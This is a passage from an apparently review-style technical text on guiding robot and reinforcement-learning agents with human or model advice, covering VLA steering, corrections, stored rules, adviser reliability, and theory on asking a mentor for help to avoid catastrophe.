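The VLA alone succeeded about 70% of the time, averaged over the same conditions. An adviser that always spoke was therefore hardly better than none, even after a search through hundreds of attempts. The published rates imply that steering would have hurt in about 44% of cases, so its benefits and harms nearly cancelled out. Most of the gain came from letting the adviser stay silent. Calibration then cut harmful steering to a quarter but added only one point of success, partly because the more cautious adviser also missed slightly more chances to help.

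On a real robot arm, harmful steering fell from 61.11% to 2.22%. One task was to put a bowl on top of a microwave and close its door. With a reworded instruction, the VLA succeeded in 66.7% of runs alone, 46.7% with the zero-threshold adviser, and 70.0% with the calibrated adviser.

The guarantee holds only under conditions like those used for calibration. If a robot was calibrated on cluttered tables and paraphrased instructions, the guarantee does not apply in a different kitchen. It also covers only the decision to speak, which the robot makes from the first image, and not problems that arise partway through the task.

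Giving new instructions during the run did help. When a person took a green cube back out of the correct basket, the VLA alone put it in the wrong one. The adviser detected the change and instructed the VLA to put the cube in the blue bin, and the robot recovered. In simulation, an adviser that could reword the instruction only once, at the start, averaged 71.3%, compared with 75.0% for one that kept updating it. The updates slowed the system from about 15 new plans a second to fewer than four.

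### Changing the words or changing the policy

The usual way to improve a VLA is to fine-tune it, or continue its training on new examples. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned the same VLA on the successful runs they had used to build the adviser.

| Simulated test conditions | VLA alone | Fine-tuned VLA | Adviser, zero threshold | Adviser, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes used to train the adviser | 51.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% | 63.8% |
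| Same scenes with new clutter | 46.7% | 50.7% | 55.0% | 54.2% |
| Other scenes, no new clutter | 92.4% | 88.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Other scenes with new clutter | 89.8% | 82.6% | 88.5% | 90.9% |

Fine-tuning improved the VLA where it had been weak but made it worse where it had been strong. An adviser doesn't change the weights, so it can always fall back on the VLA's existing abilities. In the last row, the adviser with the zero threshold still lowered success slightly, as expected when the robot already succeeds nine times out of ten and has little room to improve.

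The adviser trained on 10 successful runs per task also matched or beat a VLA fine-tuned on 50, but that comparison leaves out the runs used in the search. Trying sixteen versions 25 times each and eight of them another 75 times took 1,000 runs. On the real robot, the search used 10 and then 20 runs per version, which still came to 320 runs for a single task. Language steering seems practical when attempts are quick and easy to run, as in a simulator, or when nobody has the access needed to retrain the policy.

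### Three reasons a robot doesn't do as told

People who give commands to a robot can't try 16 phrasings 25 times each. When a command fails, they have to guess why, and the three main explanations call for different responses.

| Failure | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is incomplete | "Put the mug away", with two bins on the table | Saying which bin |
| The policy ignores or misreads the instruction | "Take the carrot by its green end", and the robot takes the other end | Other words, pointing, or training on such sentences |
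| The policy lacks the skill | "Pour the water", to a robot that has only learned to move objects | Training, or another way of controlling the robot |

All three can look the same to someone watching, but a few simple tests help distinguish them. If the robot succeeds once the instruction names every object and destination, the instruction was incomplete. If it moves the same way when told to do the opposite, the instruction is not affecting its movement. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) gives another sign. A policy may fail to pick up an unfamiliar object by name but succeed when told its position in the image, which means that it has the skill and failed because of the name.

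A missing skill is the hardest to establish, because there may always be a sentence that nobody has tried.

### What people leave out

Xu and Wu (2026) studied the first of these failures in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*. Fifty college students with no robotics experience watched videos of a simulated robot doing 15 tasks and wrote what they would say to get another person to do each one, producing 750 instructions. Xu and Wu chose a human listener because people may speak unnaturally when they think they are addressing a machine. The results therefore describe requests to other people, and people might be more explicit if they knew they were talking to a robot.

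Every task was broken into events, each with an action, an object and a destination. "Put all the yellow things in the left bin" covers three events if there are three yellow things, but describes them as one. The listener has to find the yellow things and work out that the job takes three trips.

| In the students' instructions | One event | Three or more events |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 9.1 words | 15.8 words |
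| Actions, objects and destinations mentioned in some form | 95% | 74% |
| Those named directly, without any need to look at the scene | 89% | 27% |
| Events described separately | 100% | 21% |

Instructions were longer for longer tasks, but still far too short to spell everything out. This is sensible with a human listener, who can see the table and knows what clearing it involves.

To find out which omissions matter, Xu and Wu tested three robot policies on 120 simulated tasks. They did not use the students' own sentences. A language model wrote instructions that followed the same patterns, and 20 other people who compared them with real ones picked out the human's sentence 52.8% of the time, close to guessing. The best of the policies, π0.5, gave these results when the instruction described each event separately:

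| What the policy has to work out | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Put the banana in the bowl" | 38.0% |
| Which visible object a description refers to | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 35.2% |
| The action, from the desired result | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 33.5% |
| An object or destination that nobody mentioned | "Put the banana away" | 26.9% |
| The goal, from a wish | "I want the table clear" | 22.8% |

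The policy was good at finding information in the scene but bad at inferring what a command left out. Some omissions would leave any listener unsure, such as which of two bins the speaker meant, though a person could at least ask.

Success also fell when instructions combined several events. On tasks with more than one event, success was 23.5% with a full list of steps, 15.9% when the instruction grouped objects under one verb, and 13.1% when it described them as a set. People combine events more as tasks grow, and such instructions are among those robots handle worst.

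The robot still failed most of the time even when given a complete instruction, so Xu and Wu tried giving it the same steps one at a time. For π0-FAST, an older relative of π0.5, success on the longer tasks rose from 8.2% to 19.5%. Moving the arm back to its starting position between steps raised π0.5's success by another 11.8 points, probably because the policy had seen few training examples that began where the previous step left the arm.

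A person could give steps one at a time but would have to keep watching to see when each step was finished. In the experiment, a program did this using information directly from the simulator.

### Policies that ignore corrections

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether further advice helps when a robot fails despite a complete instruction, such as telling it to reach further left after it misses a carrot. The paper distinguishes sentences about what to do, such as "put the carrot on the plate", from sentences about how to do it, such as instructions on where to grip the carrot.

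The researchers collected failed runs from five vision-language-action models (VLAs) on simulated pick-and-place tasks. A vision-language model reviewed each failure, along with extra data from the simulator, and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers checked 50 of these corrections and found that 44 matched what had gone wrong. Each VLA then repeated the run from the same starting position with the correction, with the opposite advice, or with no correction but a new random seed.

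| VLAs | Failed runs | Recovered by retrying | With the correction | With the reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general ones | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Trying again without a correction worked best. That comparison is slightly unfair to the corrections, because the corrected runs kept the random seed that had already led to failure. Runs with reversed corrections also kept that seed, so they are a fairer comparison, and no VLA did significantly better with the correct advice than with the reversed advice.

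Corrections during a run were no better. When a vision-language model gave instructions only after detecting a failure, average success fell by about one point. When it gave an instruction at every check, success fell by 12.9 points for the general VLAs and 17.0 points for the two designed to follow instructions. The language improvement, as Jeong and colleagues use the term, was clearly negative. Some of the advice may have been wrong, since the model giving it was fairly small and worked from only the current images.

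Park and colleagues suspected the training data, because most robot datasets describe a whole recording with one sentence. The reach, the grip and the lift are all labeled "put the carrot on the plate". A network can learn which task to do from these labels, but they don't connect words to particular movements. The team therefore added a sentence about the robot's motion to each segment of 43,771 recordings and retrained all five VLAs.

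After this training, the robot moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of runs, compared with about 53% without the training and 50% by chance. The harm from constant instructions fell from 13.1 points to 2.0. But for most of the VLAs, corrections still did no better than a retry, because a robot can move left when told to and still fail to pick up the carrot.

The retrained VLAs also improved only on the kinds of sentence in the new training data, most of which were about directions. In another test, a transparent barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and only the instruction indicated which side was open. The gripper passed over the barrier in every successful run. The retrained VLAs did no better than chance when told to hold the carrot by its green end. Watkins and colleagues had found something similar in their small grid worlds, where agents had to learn each form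 of advice before it helped them.

### Corrections that bypass the policy's reading

If a VLA can't connect "further left" with a movement, another program can make the connection for it. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a person watches a failed run and writes one sentence about it, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window. The system then adds a small push to the VLA's actions during that window, without ever giving the VLA the sentence.

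The push can correct only some failures. Kwon and colleagues classified the failures of two VLAs, one annotator labelling them by instruction:

| What went wrong | Share of failing instructions |
|---|---|
| Misread a phrase such as "the middle bowl" | 47–50% |
| Took the wrong object | 22–25% |
| Reached the right object but moved too far, too little or too weakly | 22–23% |
| Did the first step and abandoned the second | 5–7% |

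Only the third kind involves adding or removing a few centimetres. The first two are misreadings and make up over 70% of the total, although a misreading can be hard to distinguish from an incomplete instruction. For example, "the middle bowl" meant the one in the middle of the row on the table, but the VLA took the bowl in the middle of the picture.

The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves. Replaying one correction per task recovered 65 of 139 failed runs on tasks like those in the VLA's training, and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers did not test retries without a correction for comparison. Such retries often worked for Park and colleagues, so some of these recoveries were probably luck.

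The improvements on a real robot arm were too large to be explained by chance. After the researchers moved the robot's base, the robot kept missing its grasps and succeeded in only 10 of 30 attempts in each of two tasks with familiar objects. Corrections that took 40 to 80 seconds to write raised success to 30 of 30 in both tasks. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 of 30.

A correction that fixes one run can ruin another. The simulated figures count only runs that had failed without correction, but for a task with a microwave, Kwon and colleagues also replayed the correction on all 50 runs. It fixed 5 of the 9 failures but ruined 8 of the 41 successes, so the number of successful runs fell from 41 to 38. On the real arm, the researchers wrote corrections only for sets of ten attempts in which the robot had succeeded at most twice, so there were few successes to ruin. The same kind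 of missed grasp recurred throughout each set, so one corrective push could work for all ten attempts.

GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model, also wrote corrections from the same videos. Its corrections recovered none of the simulated failures in up to ten attempts at each. The test used only one model with simple prompts, but the result fits the idea that people are good at seeing how large a miss was and when it happened.

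People can also show a robot where to go, which avoids words altogether. With the system that Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *RoboPrompt*, a user draws a line on the camera image, marks a point or gives a rough direction. A small separate network turns this into a draft of the movement, *a*, and the system mixes the draft with random noise ε:

$$z = (1-\gamma)\,a + \gamma\,\varepsilon$$

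The robot's policy is of a type that normally produces movements by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Here it starts from *z* instead. With γ = 0, the robot executes the draft exactly. With γ = 1, nothing of the draft remains and the policy acts as usual. The system raises γ after each short series of movements, so the user's drawing dominates at first and the policy gradually takes over the fine work. (The full method also shapes the noise to make this handover smoother.)

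In one test, a robot had to put bread in a pot or in one of two toaster slots. The descriptions in its training recordings were the same for all three targets, so it could not have learned from language which one to choose. Across three policies, the robot followed the direction of at least 97% of the prompts. With π0.5 and two or three prompts per run, average task progress rose from 59.6% to between 72.4% and 89.8%, depending on the target.

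Six first-time users then had a five-minute introduction and five attempts each at the bread task. They got about as far as experienced users and much further than the robot did alone. The experienced users needed fewer prompts because they knew the policy well enough to anticipate its mistakes.

The prompts can also become training data. Zou and colleagues retrained on successful steered runs, after discarding those that were slow or jerky. After two or three rounds, the average number of interventions in three tasks fell from 2.86 to 1.60. In a separate comparison, the robot did worse when the slow and jerky runs were kept.

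### Skills that no sentence supplies

Kwon and colleagues also asked their robot to fold a shirt and stack boxes after they had moved its base. It failed all 30 attempts, with and without a correction, and never completed more than one step. The robot had scored 92.5% on folding before the move, so the skill was missing only in the new position. Jeong and colleagues saw the same limit in simulation, where the VLA, the fine-tuned VLA and the language adviser failed every run on seven of 13 new combinations of familiar steps.

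When the policy lacks the skill, the correction has to change something other than the command. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) replaces the VLA with a program that a language model writes for each task, using ready-made tools for finding objects, gripping them and planning movements. If the robot fails, a person says what went wrong, for instance that the grip was too high. The language model rewrites the program and saves the correction as a general rule, which it reads before writing later programs.

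In tests on eight tasks with a real arm, an expert corrected the program up to five times per task, and the final program succeeded in 65 of 80 runs. When a vision-language model made the corrections instead, the program succeeded in 30. π0.5 succeeded in 29, nearly all of them simple pick-and-place runs. π0.5 never folded a cloth, which the corrected program did in eight of ten runs, but it did better than the program at putting a block in a basket.

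Chen and colleagues also had six participants teach the robot to stand a cup upright on a table and then a box upright on a shelf. Participants used ordinary language, for example asking the robot to grasp a bit further to the left. On average, they had to correct the robot 4.67 times per trial when it started without saved rules and 0.83 times when it had the rules from their own earlier session (p = 0.036). In trials of the second task where nobody could correct the robot, it failed for all six participants without the saved rules and succeeded for four with them.

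The saved rules depend on what happened to go wrong. All three participants who had given at least two corrections on the first task succeeded on the second, while two of the three who had given only one failed. If the robot happened to grip the cup well, nobody corrected it, so it had no rule to help when it gripped the box badly. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), typed corrections from 12 participants changed the robot's estimate of their preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, rather than its instructions for a particular movement.

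## How far an agent should trust its adviser

A system that saves a person's corrections as lasting rules also saves the person's mistakes. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) lists several reasons advice can be wrong: the adviser was careless, misunderstood the task, spoke too late or meant harm, or the system misheard. The agent usually cannot tell which advice is wrong, because it would need to know the solution already. It can only decide how much weight to give advice in general, how long to keep it and when to ask for more.

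### Two advisers with the same accuracy

An adviser's accuracy is the share of their advice that is correct for the state in which the agent applies it. Availability is how often they give advice. Consistency is whether they give the same advice when the same state recurs, though a perfectly consistent adviser can still be wrong.

Suppose two people advise the can-collecting robot, and both are right 80% of the time. One knows the best action in every situation but presses the wrong button one time in five. The other never presses the wrong button but misunderstands a fifth of the situations, perhaps because they think the dock is out of order. After one comment on each situation, the two records look the same. The difference appears when the advisers comment repeatedly on whether an action is right and the robot goes with the majority:

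| Comments per situation | Correct majorities, random slips | Correct majorities, fixed misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 80% |
| 11 | 99% | 80% |

Most people probably make both kinds of error, and they are likely to make more of the fixed kind in subjects they know less well. Dagenais and David, whose method lets advice include a stated level of uncertainty, give the example of a mechanical engineer who has to comment on an electro-mechanical design.

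### Policy shaping

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed a way to weigh an adviser's word against the agent's own experience. The person gives evaluative feedback, labeling actions "right" or "wrong" after the agent has taken them. Earlier methods had turned such labels into rewards, for example +1 and −1, but *Policy Shaping* treats them as evidence about which action is best. The method works equally well for advice that names an action.

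Let *C* be the accuracy the agent assumes, and suppose an action has received *r* "right" labels and *w* "wrong" ones. If the action really is right, the probability of those labels is proportional to *C<sup>r</sup>*(1 − *C*)<sup>*w*</sup>. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to (1 − *C*)<sup>*r*</sup>*C<sup>w</sup>*. An agent that started out undecided can compare the two, and most of the terms cancel:

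$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}, \qquad d = r - w$$

Only the difference *d* matters, so seven "right" labels and five "wrong" ones count the same as two "right" labels alone.

With *C* = 0.8 and *d* = 2, the agent calculates a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If the adviser's true accuracy is 0.6, the correct probability is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. The agent then expects to be wrong about such an action one time in 17, but is wrong nearly one time in three.

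The agent then multiplies the adviser's probabilities by its own, as Harrison's Frogger agents did with explanations. Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has only one best action, so a label in favour of one action counts against the others. Suppose the robot's battery is low and recharging has two "right" labels. With *C* = 0.8, recharging gets a weight of 0.8² = 0.64 and each of the other actions gets 0.2² = 0.04. The robot's own probabilities here are invented:

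| Action | Robot's own probability | Combined, assuming *C* = 0.8 | Combined, assuming *C* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| wait | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| recharge | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

The same two labels make the robot nearly certain to recharge in one case and leave it close to undecided in the other.

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The adviser was a program that knew the best action in every state and made errors at a set rate. When it labeled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and the best of three rival methods scored 0.58, on a scale where 0 is the unassisted learner's performance. When labels were rarer or less reliable, the gains shrank and one rival sometimes did better than policy shaping. But policy shaping never did noticeably worse than the unassisted learner, while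 each of the rivals did at least once.

They also gave the agent wrong values of *C*. The true accuracy was 0.8, and the program labelled about half of the actions. An agent that assumed 0.55 learned little faster than one without labels. Surprisingly, an agent that assumed 1.0 learned faster than one that assumed the correct 0.8. This is probably because the program's errors were random and its labels frequent, so the majority label for each action was soon correct and trusting it fully did little harm. Griffith and colleagues warn that overrating can still lead to a poor policy, especially when labels are rare. With an assumed accuracy of 1.0, a single mistaken "wrong" label rules out the best action until another label cancels it.

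### Ten labels from one belief

The formula counts every label as new evidence. On that assumption, enough labels will identify the best action, however inaccurate the adviser is, unless the accuracy is exactly 0.5.

The person who thinks the dock is out of order breaks the assumption. Each time the robot waits on a low battery, they say "right". With *C* = 0.8, each label multiplies the odds in favour of waiting by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so after ten labels the odds are 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million to one. But all ten labels come from one belief, which the person formed before giving any of them, so together they provide no more evidence than one label, which gives odds of four to one. The robot cannot tell this from the labels, because ten independent judgements would look the same.

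Language-model advisers have the same weakness. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) note in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* that repeated calls with the same prompt tend to reproduce one error instead of giving independent opinions. Repeated calls to one model are therefore a poor substitute for consulting several advisers.

An adviser who is wrong nearly all the time can be useful if the agent knows this. With *C* = 0.2, two "right" labels give a probability of 0.06, so the agent does the opposite of what the adviser wants. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns how far to trust each of several simulated experts, who state preferences between behaviours. In one set of 200 runs, one of the four experts was unreliable in various ways. The method always identified which way round the experts' preferences should go, while a standard version did so in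 about 16% to 39% of runs. The new method gave an expert who always preferred the worse behaviour a strongly negative weight, which turned those preferences into good evidence. An expert who did so only some of the time got a weight near zero, because random reversals have no consistent pattern that the method could invert.

That method could compare the unreliable expert with three others. An agent with a single adviser can check the advice only against its own rewards, and it may take a long time to learn from them that the adviser is wrong.

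### Keeping advice for later

In many systems the agent uses a piece of advice once and discards it, so the person has to repeat it whenever the situation recurs. Bignold and colleagues instead had the agent follow the advice and save the recommended action with the state. When the agent returns to that state and receives no new advice, it repeats the saved action with a probability that starts at 80% and falls by 5% each episode. Otherwise it chooses its own action. The probability falls for both good and bad advice because the agent cannot distinguish them, but good advice should already have shaped the agent's own estimates by the time it fades.

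The test was the hill-climbing task Mountain Car, divided into 400 states. Programs gave the advice:

| Simulated adviser | Accuracy | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% |
| Realistic (figures from an earlier trial with people) | 94.9% | 47.3% |
| Pessimistic | 47.4% | 23.7% |

With the realistic adviser, an agent that stored advice learned almost immediately, while one that used each piece only once took longer. The agent that stored advice also needed far less of it, averaging 255 pieces per run compared with 134,590 for the other agent.

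The agent had to follow its stored advice less over time, even when the adviser was right 95% of the time. An agent that always obeyed the advice did well for a few episodes and then got worse, until the car could no longer build up enough momentum. The adviser gave advice only once for each state, so the agent stored any random mistake and repeated it every time it returned to that state. At 95% accuracy, about 13 of the 255 stored actions would be wrong.

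Storing the pessimistic adviser's advice did more harm than good, even with fading. An agent without a memory received advice on about a quarter of its steps, and the next piece might be better, whereas an agent with a memory repeated the first advice it received, initially 80% of the time.

Rules reduce the adviser's work further. In the same paper, programs that gave rules, such as accelerating in the direction the car is already moving, needed 2 or 3 interactions, compared with up to 254 for advice on single states. The agents learned about equally well. In a simulated driving task, rules took 2 interactions instead of 232. Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long people take to think of such rules. A flaw in a rule also affects every state the rule covers. The driving rule was to turn away from any obstacle, but the fastest route sometimes runs close to one, so the agent had to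 learn when to ignore the rule.

When the adviser commented only on the few states at the bottom of the valley, the Mountain Car agents performed worse than an unassisted one. Bignold and colleagues suspect that the advice faded too slowly and kept influencing the agents after it had stopped being useful.

### Reusing advice in similar states

Stored advice is of little use to a robot that never sees exactly the same state twice. Cruz, Bignold and colleagues (2022), in *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, therefore sort states into clusters and attach each piece of advice to a whole cluster. In a simulated household where the state was a camera image and the adviser was again a program, a robot that reused advice this way learned slightly sooner than one that used each piece only once.

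The clusters can be very coarse. Liang and Cruz (2026) observe in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* that an earlier version of the household experiment had only four clusters for all possible images. With so few, an agent advised to turn left at a table may also turn left in the middle of an empty room.

Liang and Cruz replace the clusters with a neural network that condenses the last 16 states into a list of numbers. They train it to predict what a teacher would do, so situations that call for similar actions get similar lists. When the adviser is silent, the agent proceeds as follows:

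1. It looks for stored situations whose lists are close enough to the current one.
2. It takes the five closest and lets them vote. If actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, it averages them instead.
3. It discards the result if the five disagree too much. Without this check, one push to the left and one to the right could average out to no push at all.
4. It follows the result with a probability that starts at 80% and falls over time.

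The advisers were trained networks that gave advice on half of the steps. In the main experiments, they always recommended the action they would have taken themselves. Liang and Cruz count this as 100% accuracy, although the networks did not perform the tasks perfectly. Agents with the new method improved faster early in training on all four tasks, which ranged from balancing a pole to walking on four legs. On the walking task, the new method reused advice about 120,000 times, while memory that required an exact match never reused any.

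The early gains didn't always last. In a pendulum task with continuous actions, rewards fell again in later episodes, probably because the agent was still averaging in advice that no longer suited it. On the walking task, a looser standard of similarity gave the agent a faster start but kept it from settling on a good policy.

Liang and Cruz also reduced the adviser's accuracy to 90% on the walking task. The new method was still sensitive to bad advice, as were the older ones. This makes sense, because a better memory helps the agent match advice to a situation but not judge whether the advice is good. The early gains may also be partly due to the network's training, which had already used a large number of the teacher's actions. A human adviser could not easily supply that many examples.

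### A sensible rule about ladders

Advice that seems correct can still do harm. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. With the enemies removed, an agent could learn to play nearly perfectly on its own. The researchers then added a rule to go up whenever the agent was on a ladder, and raised the estimated value of climbing up to match. The agent began to climb down ladders so that it could climb them again.

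As an invented example, suppose the rule holds the estimate for climbing at 10, while walking on from the top of the ladder is really worth 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping back down onto the ladder seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent goes back down. The rule is good advice about what to do on a ladder, but the system caused the error by storing it as a claim that being on a ladder is valuable. A bonus based on potentials would have penalized the agent for climbing down.

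The measured harm was smaller than the story suggests. Golivand and colleagues counted how many of three good rules, written by the language model GPT-5, the trained agent obeyed. It obeyed all three with no advice and with the ladder rule alone. The count dropped to two only when they combined the ladder rule with extra rewards.

Their remedy is for the agent to ask for advice where it is unsure. After each round of training it plays some test games and computes the entropy of its policy in every state it visits:

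$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent chooses action *a* in state *s*. If it chooses between three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39. The agent shows the state with the highest entropy to an expert, who names one or more good actions and can also say which features of the state matter. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the expert says to go up because oxygen is low. The agent can then apply the advice whenever oxygen is low, whatever else is on the screen. Like Bignold's agents, it follows stored advice only some of the time.

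| Advice | Kangaroo with an enemy | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 21% |
| Ladder rule from the start | 25% | not tested |
| On request, actions only | 75% | 44% |
| On request, with the features that matter | 100% | 75% |

The percentages are shares of the good rules that the trained agent obeyed. The agent could ask only three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest, so these large gains took very little of the expert's time. Golivand and colleagues don't say who the expert was. They also didn't test advice on request in the version of Kangaroo where the ladder rule had caused the loop. The new method still raises the value of advised actions, so it may have the same fault.

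### Whether uncertainty is a good reason to ask

Golivand and colleagues compared asking for advice in uncertain states with not asking at all. They did not test asking at random, which in Amir's Pac-Man experiments had worked better than asking when uncertain. An agent that asks only when it is uncertain also won't ask in states where it is confident and wrong.

Shihab and colleagues designed an agent that predicts the answers its adviser might give, works out what it would do after each one, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking by a safety margin. The agent then uses a separate test to decide whether to act on the answer. If the agent is unsure between two equally good actions, it has no reason to ask, because no answer would make it better off.

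The new method was tested on two BabyAI tasks, with small language models as advisers. An agent that asked for advice at every step did significantly worse than one that never asked, because the adviser's mediocre suggestions kept overriding the agent's improving policy. An agent that asked whenever it was uncertain also did worse than one that never asked, because it was uncertain almost everywhere. The new method asked about 80 times over 60 episodes instead of 3,400. It improved the average return by about 0.03 on one task and made no difference on the other.

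Shihab and colleagues then tested whether it mattered when the agent asked its questions. They gave other agents the same number of questions to ask either at random times or early on. The new method beat random timing in only one of four comparisons and never beat early questions. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking rarely. Similarly, most of the benefit of steering robots with sentences came from knowing when to say nothing.

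The safety margin in these tests came from a rough calibration. Shihab and colleagues also computed a margin that their theorem supports, but it was larger than the value of any possible answer, so an agent that used it never asked a question.

### Guarantees when mistakes can be undone

Theoretical analysis can show what an agent risks by trusting its adviser, but only under strong assumptions. The results usually concern regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned.

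Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, study advice given as a complete table of predicted Q-values, which the agent receives before it starts. They have in mind predictions from a simulator or an earlier task, since few people could fill in such a table. The agent plays many episodes and starts afresh each time, so no mistake is final.

The simplest case is a row of levers that give different average rewards. The agent generally pulls the lever with the highest predicted reward. If that prediction is too high, the agent soon lowers its estimate, because the rewards are lower than predicted. A prediction that is too low can be much more harmful. Suppose the best lever gives 0.9 on average but the advice predicts 0.5, and the second-best lever gives 0.8, as predicted. The agent pulls the second-best lever, gets the reward it expected and never tries the best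 one. It loses an average of 0.1 on every pull for as long as it plays.

Golowich and Moitra single out advice that never underrates the best action, and call it a distillation. With such advice, regret depends mainly on how many worse actions look at least as good as the best one, and hardly at all on the total number of actions.

An agent that can't be sure of its advice has to spend some time ignoring it. In the lever problem it explores on its own for a fraction λ of the *T* pulls, and it afterwards corrects any prediction that its experience contradicts. With *A* levers, *G* of them misleadingly attractive, the regret grows no faster than

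$$\sqrt{GT} + \sqrt{\lambda AT} \;\;\text{(distillation)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{AT/\lambda} \;\;\text{(any advice at all)}$$

if one leaves out constants and logarithms. For 100 levers, four misleading ones and a million pulls, the limits are:

| Strategy | Best lever not underrated | Any advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the advice | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Explore for 10% of the time | 5,200 | 32,000 |
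| Explore for 1% of the time | 3,000 | 100,000 |

An agent that explores less gains more from good advice but has a weaker guarantee against bad advice. In this example, the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, so relying on the advice makes sense only if the adviser is probably right about the best lever. The same trade-off holds for problems with many states, where an error in one state can spread to the estimates for others.

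With human advice too, underrating an action probably does more harm than overrating it. An agent that is told to take a bad action wastes a few attempts, but one that is warned off the best action may never discover how good it is. The Mario agents that got mediocre advice had a similar problem.

An agent can also learn how reliable its adviser is. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that sees an expert's winnings but not which lever the expert pulls. If the expert is known to play perfectly, the learner can rule out every possible world in which perfect play would produce different winnings. But if the learner wrongly assumes perfect play, it may rule out the real world too, and no later evidence can bring it back. The learner then becomes sure of the wrong answer and keeps losing at a steady rate. They propose that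 the learner should infer from the evidence when to trust the expert, so that it can still revise its conclusions.

### Guarantees when one mistake is final

Trying every action is a bad idea if one of them leads to a trap, which Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a state from which the agent can never recover its losses. In her example, action *a* gives a reward of 1 every time, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot find out safely, and no algorithm does well in both.

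Kosoy lets the agent delegate single decisions to an adviser, who acts in its place while it watches. The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state must have at least some small probability ε of taking the best long-term action. The adviser can otherwise be quite bad at the task, so always delegating would be safe but might earn very little reward.

The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves in it. From time to time it picks one at random, with probability proportional to its current belief in each, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because this adviser never enters traps. Otherwise the agent lets the adviser choose the action.

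The adviser would choose only *a* in one of the two worlds above and only *b* in the other. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates. When it sees the adviser take *a*, it rules out the other world and from then on takes *a* without delegating again.

In general, the number of delegations grows very slowly as the agent plans further ahead. If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on delegations grows about 10 times and the limit on regret about 1,000 times, so the limit on the share of reward lost falls to about a tenth of its earlier value. The proof assumes that the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite, that one of the hypotheses is true, and that the designer fixes the planning horizon in advance.

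An obvious objection is that the theory assumes an adviser who reliably avoids catastrophe, which is the hardest thing to get. Someone may be safe when acting alone but dangerous when an agent hands over control in the middle of a plan. If the agent has half built a nuclear reactor and the adviser knows nothing about reactors, the adviser's next action could easily cause a catastrophe.

One reply is that some such assumption is unavoidable. Kosoy argues that no agent can escape traps without prior knowledge, and that for any task a person can already do, the person has that knowledge. In the reactor case, the adviser could also keep a written record of their reasons, which the agent would learn to imitate along with the actions. An adviser who would never work on a reactor without first reading an explanation would then teach the agent to write one before it starts. This idea is informal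 and not part of the proof. It also replaces the original problem with that of building an agent whose plans people can read and understand.

Later work requires less of the adviser. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe and have the agent maximise the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent either has to keep asking its mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, in a precise sense from learning theory, the agent can ask less and less often while its shortfall in safety approaches zero as the time horizon grows.

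A related paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), sets the goal of avoiding catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. The mentor no longer has to be perfect, but the guarantee only makes the agent about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe at every step, an agent that matches the mentor exactly has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

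## Written feedback as a training signal for language-model agents

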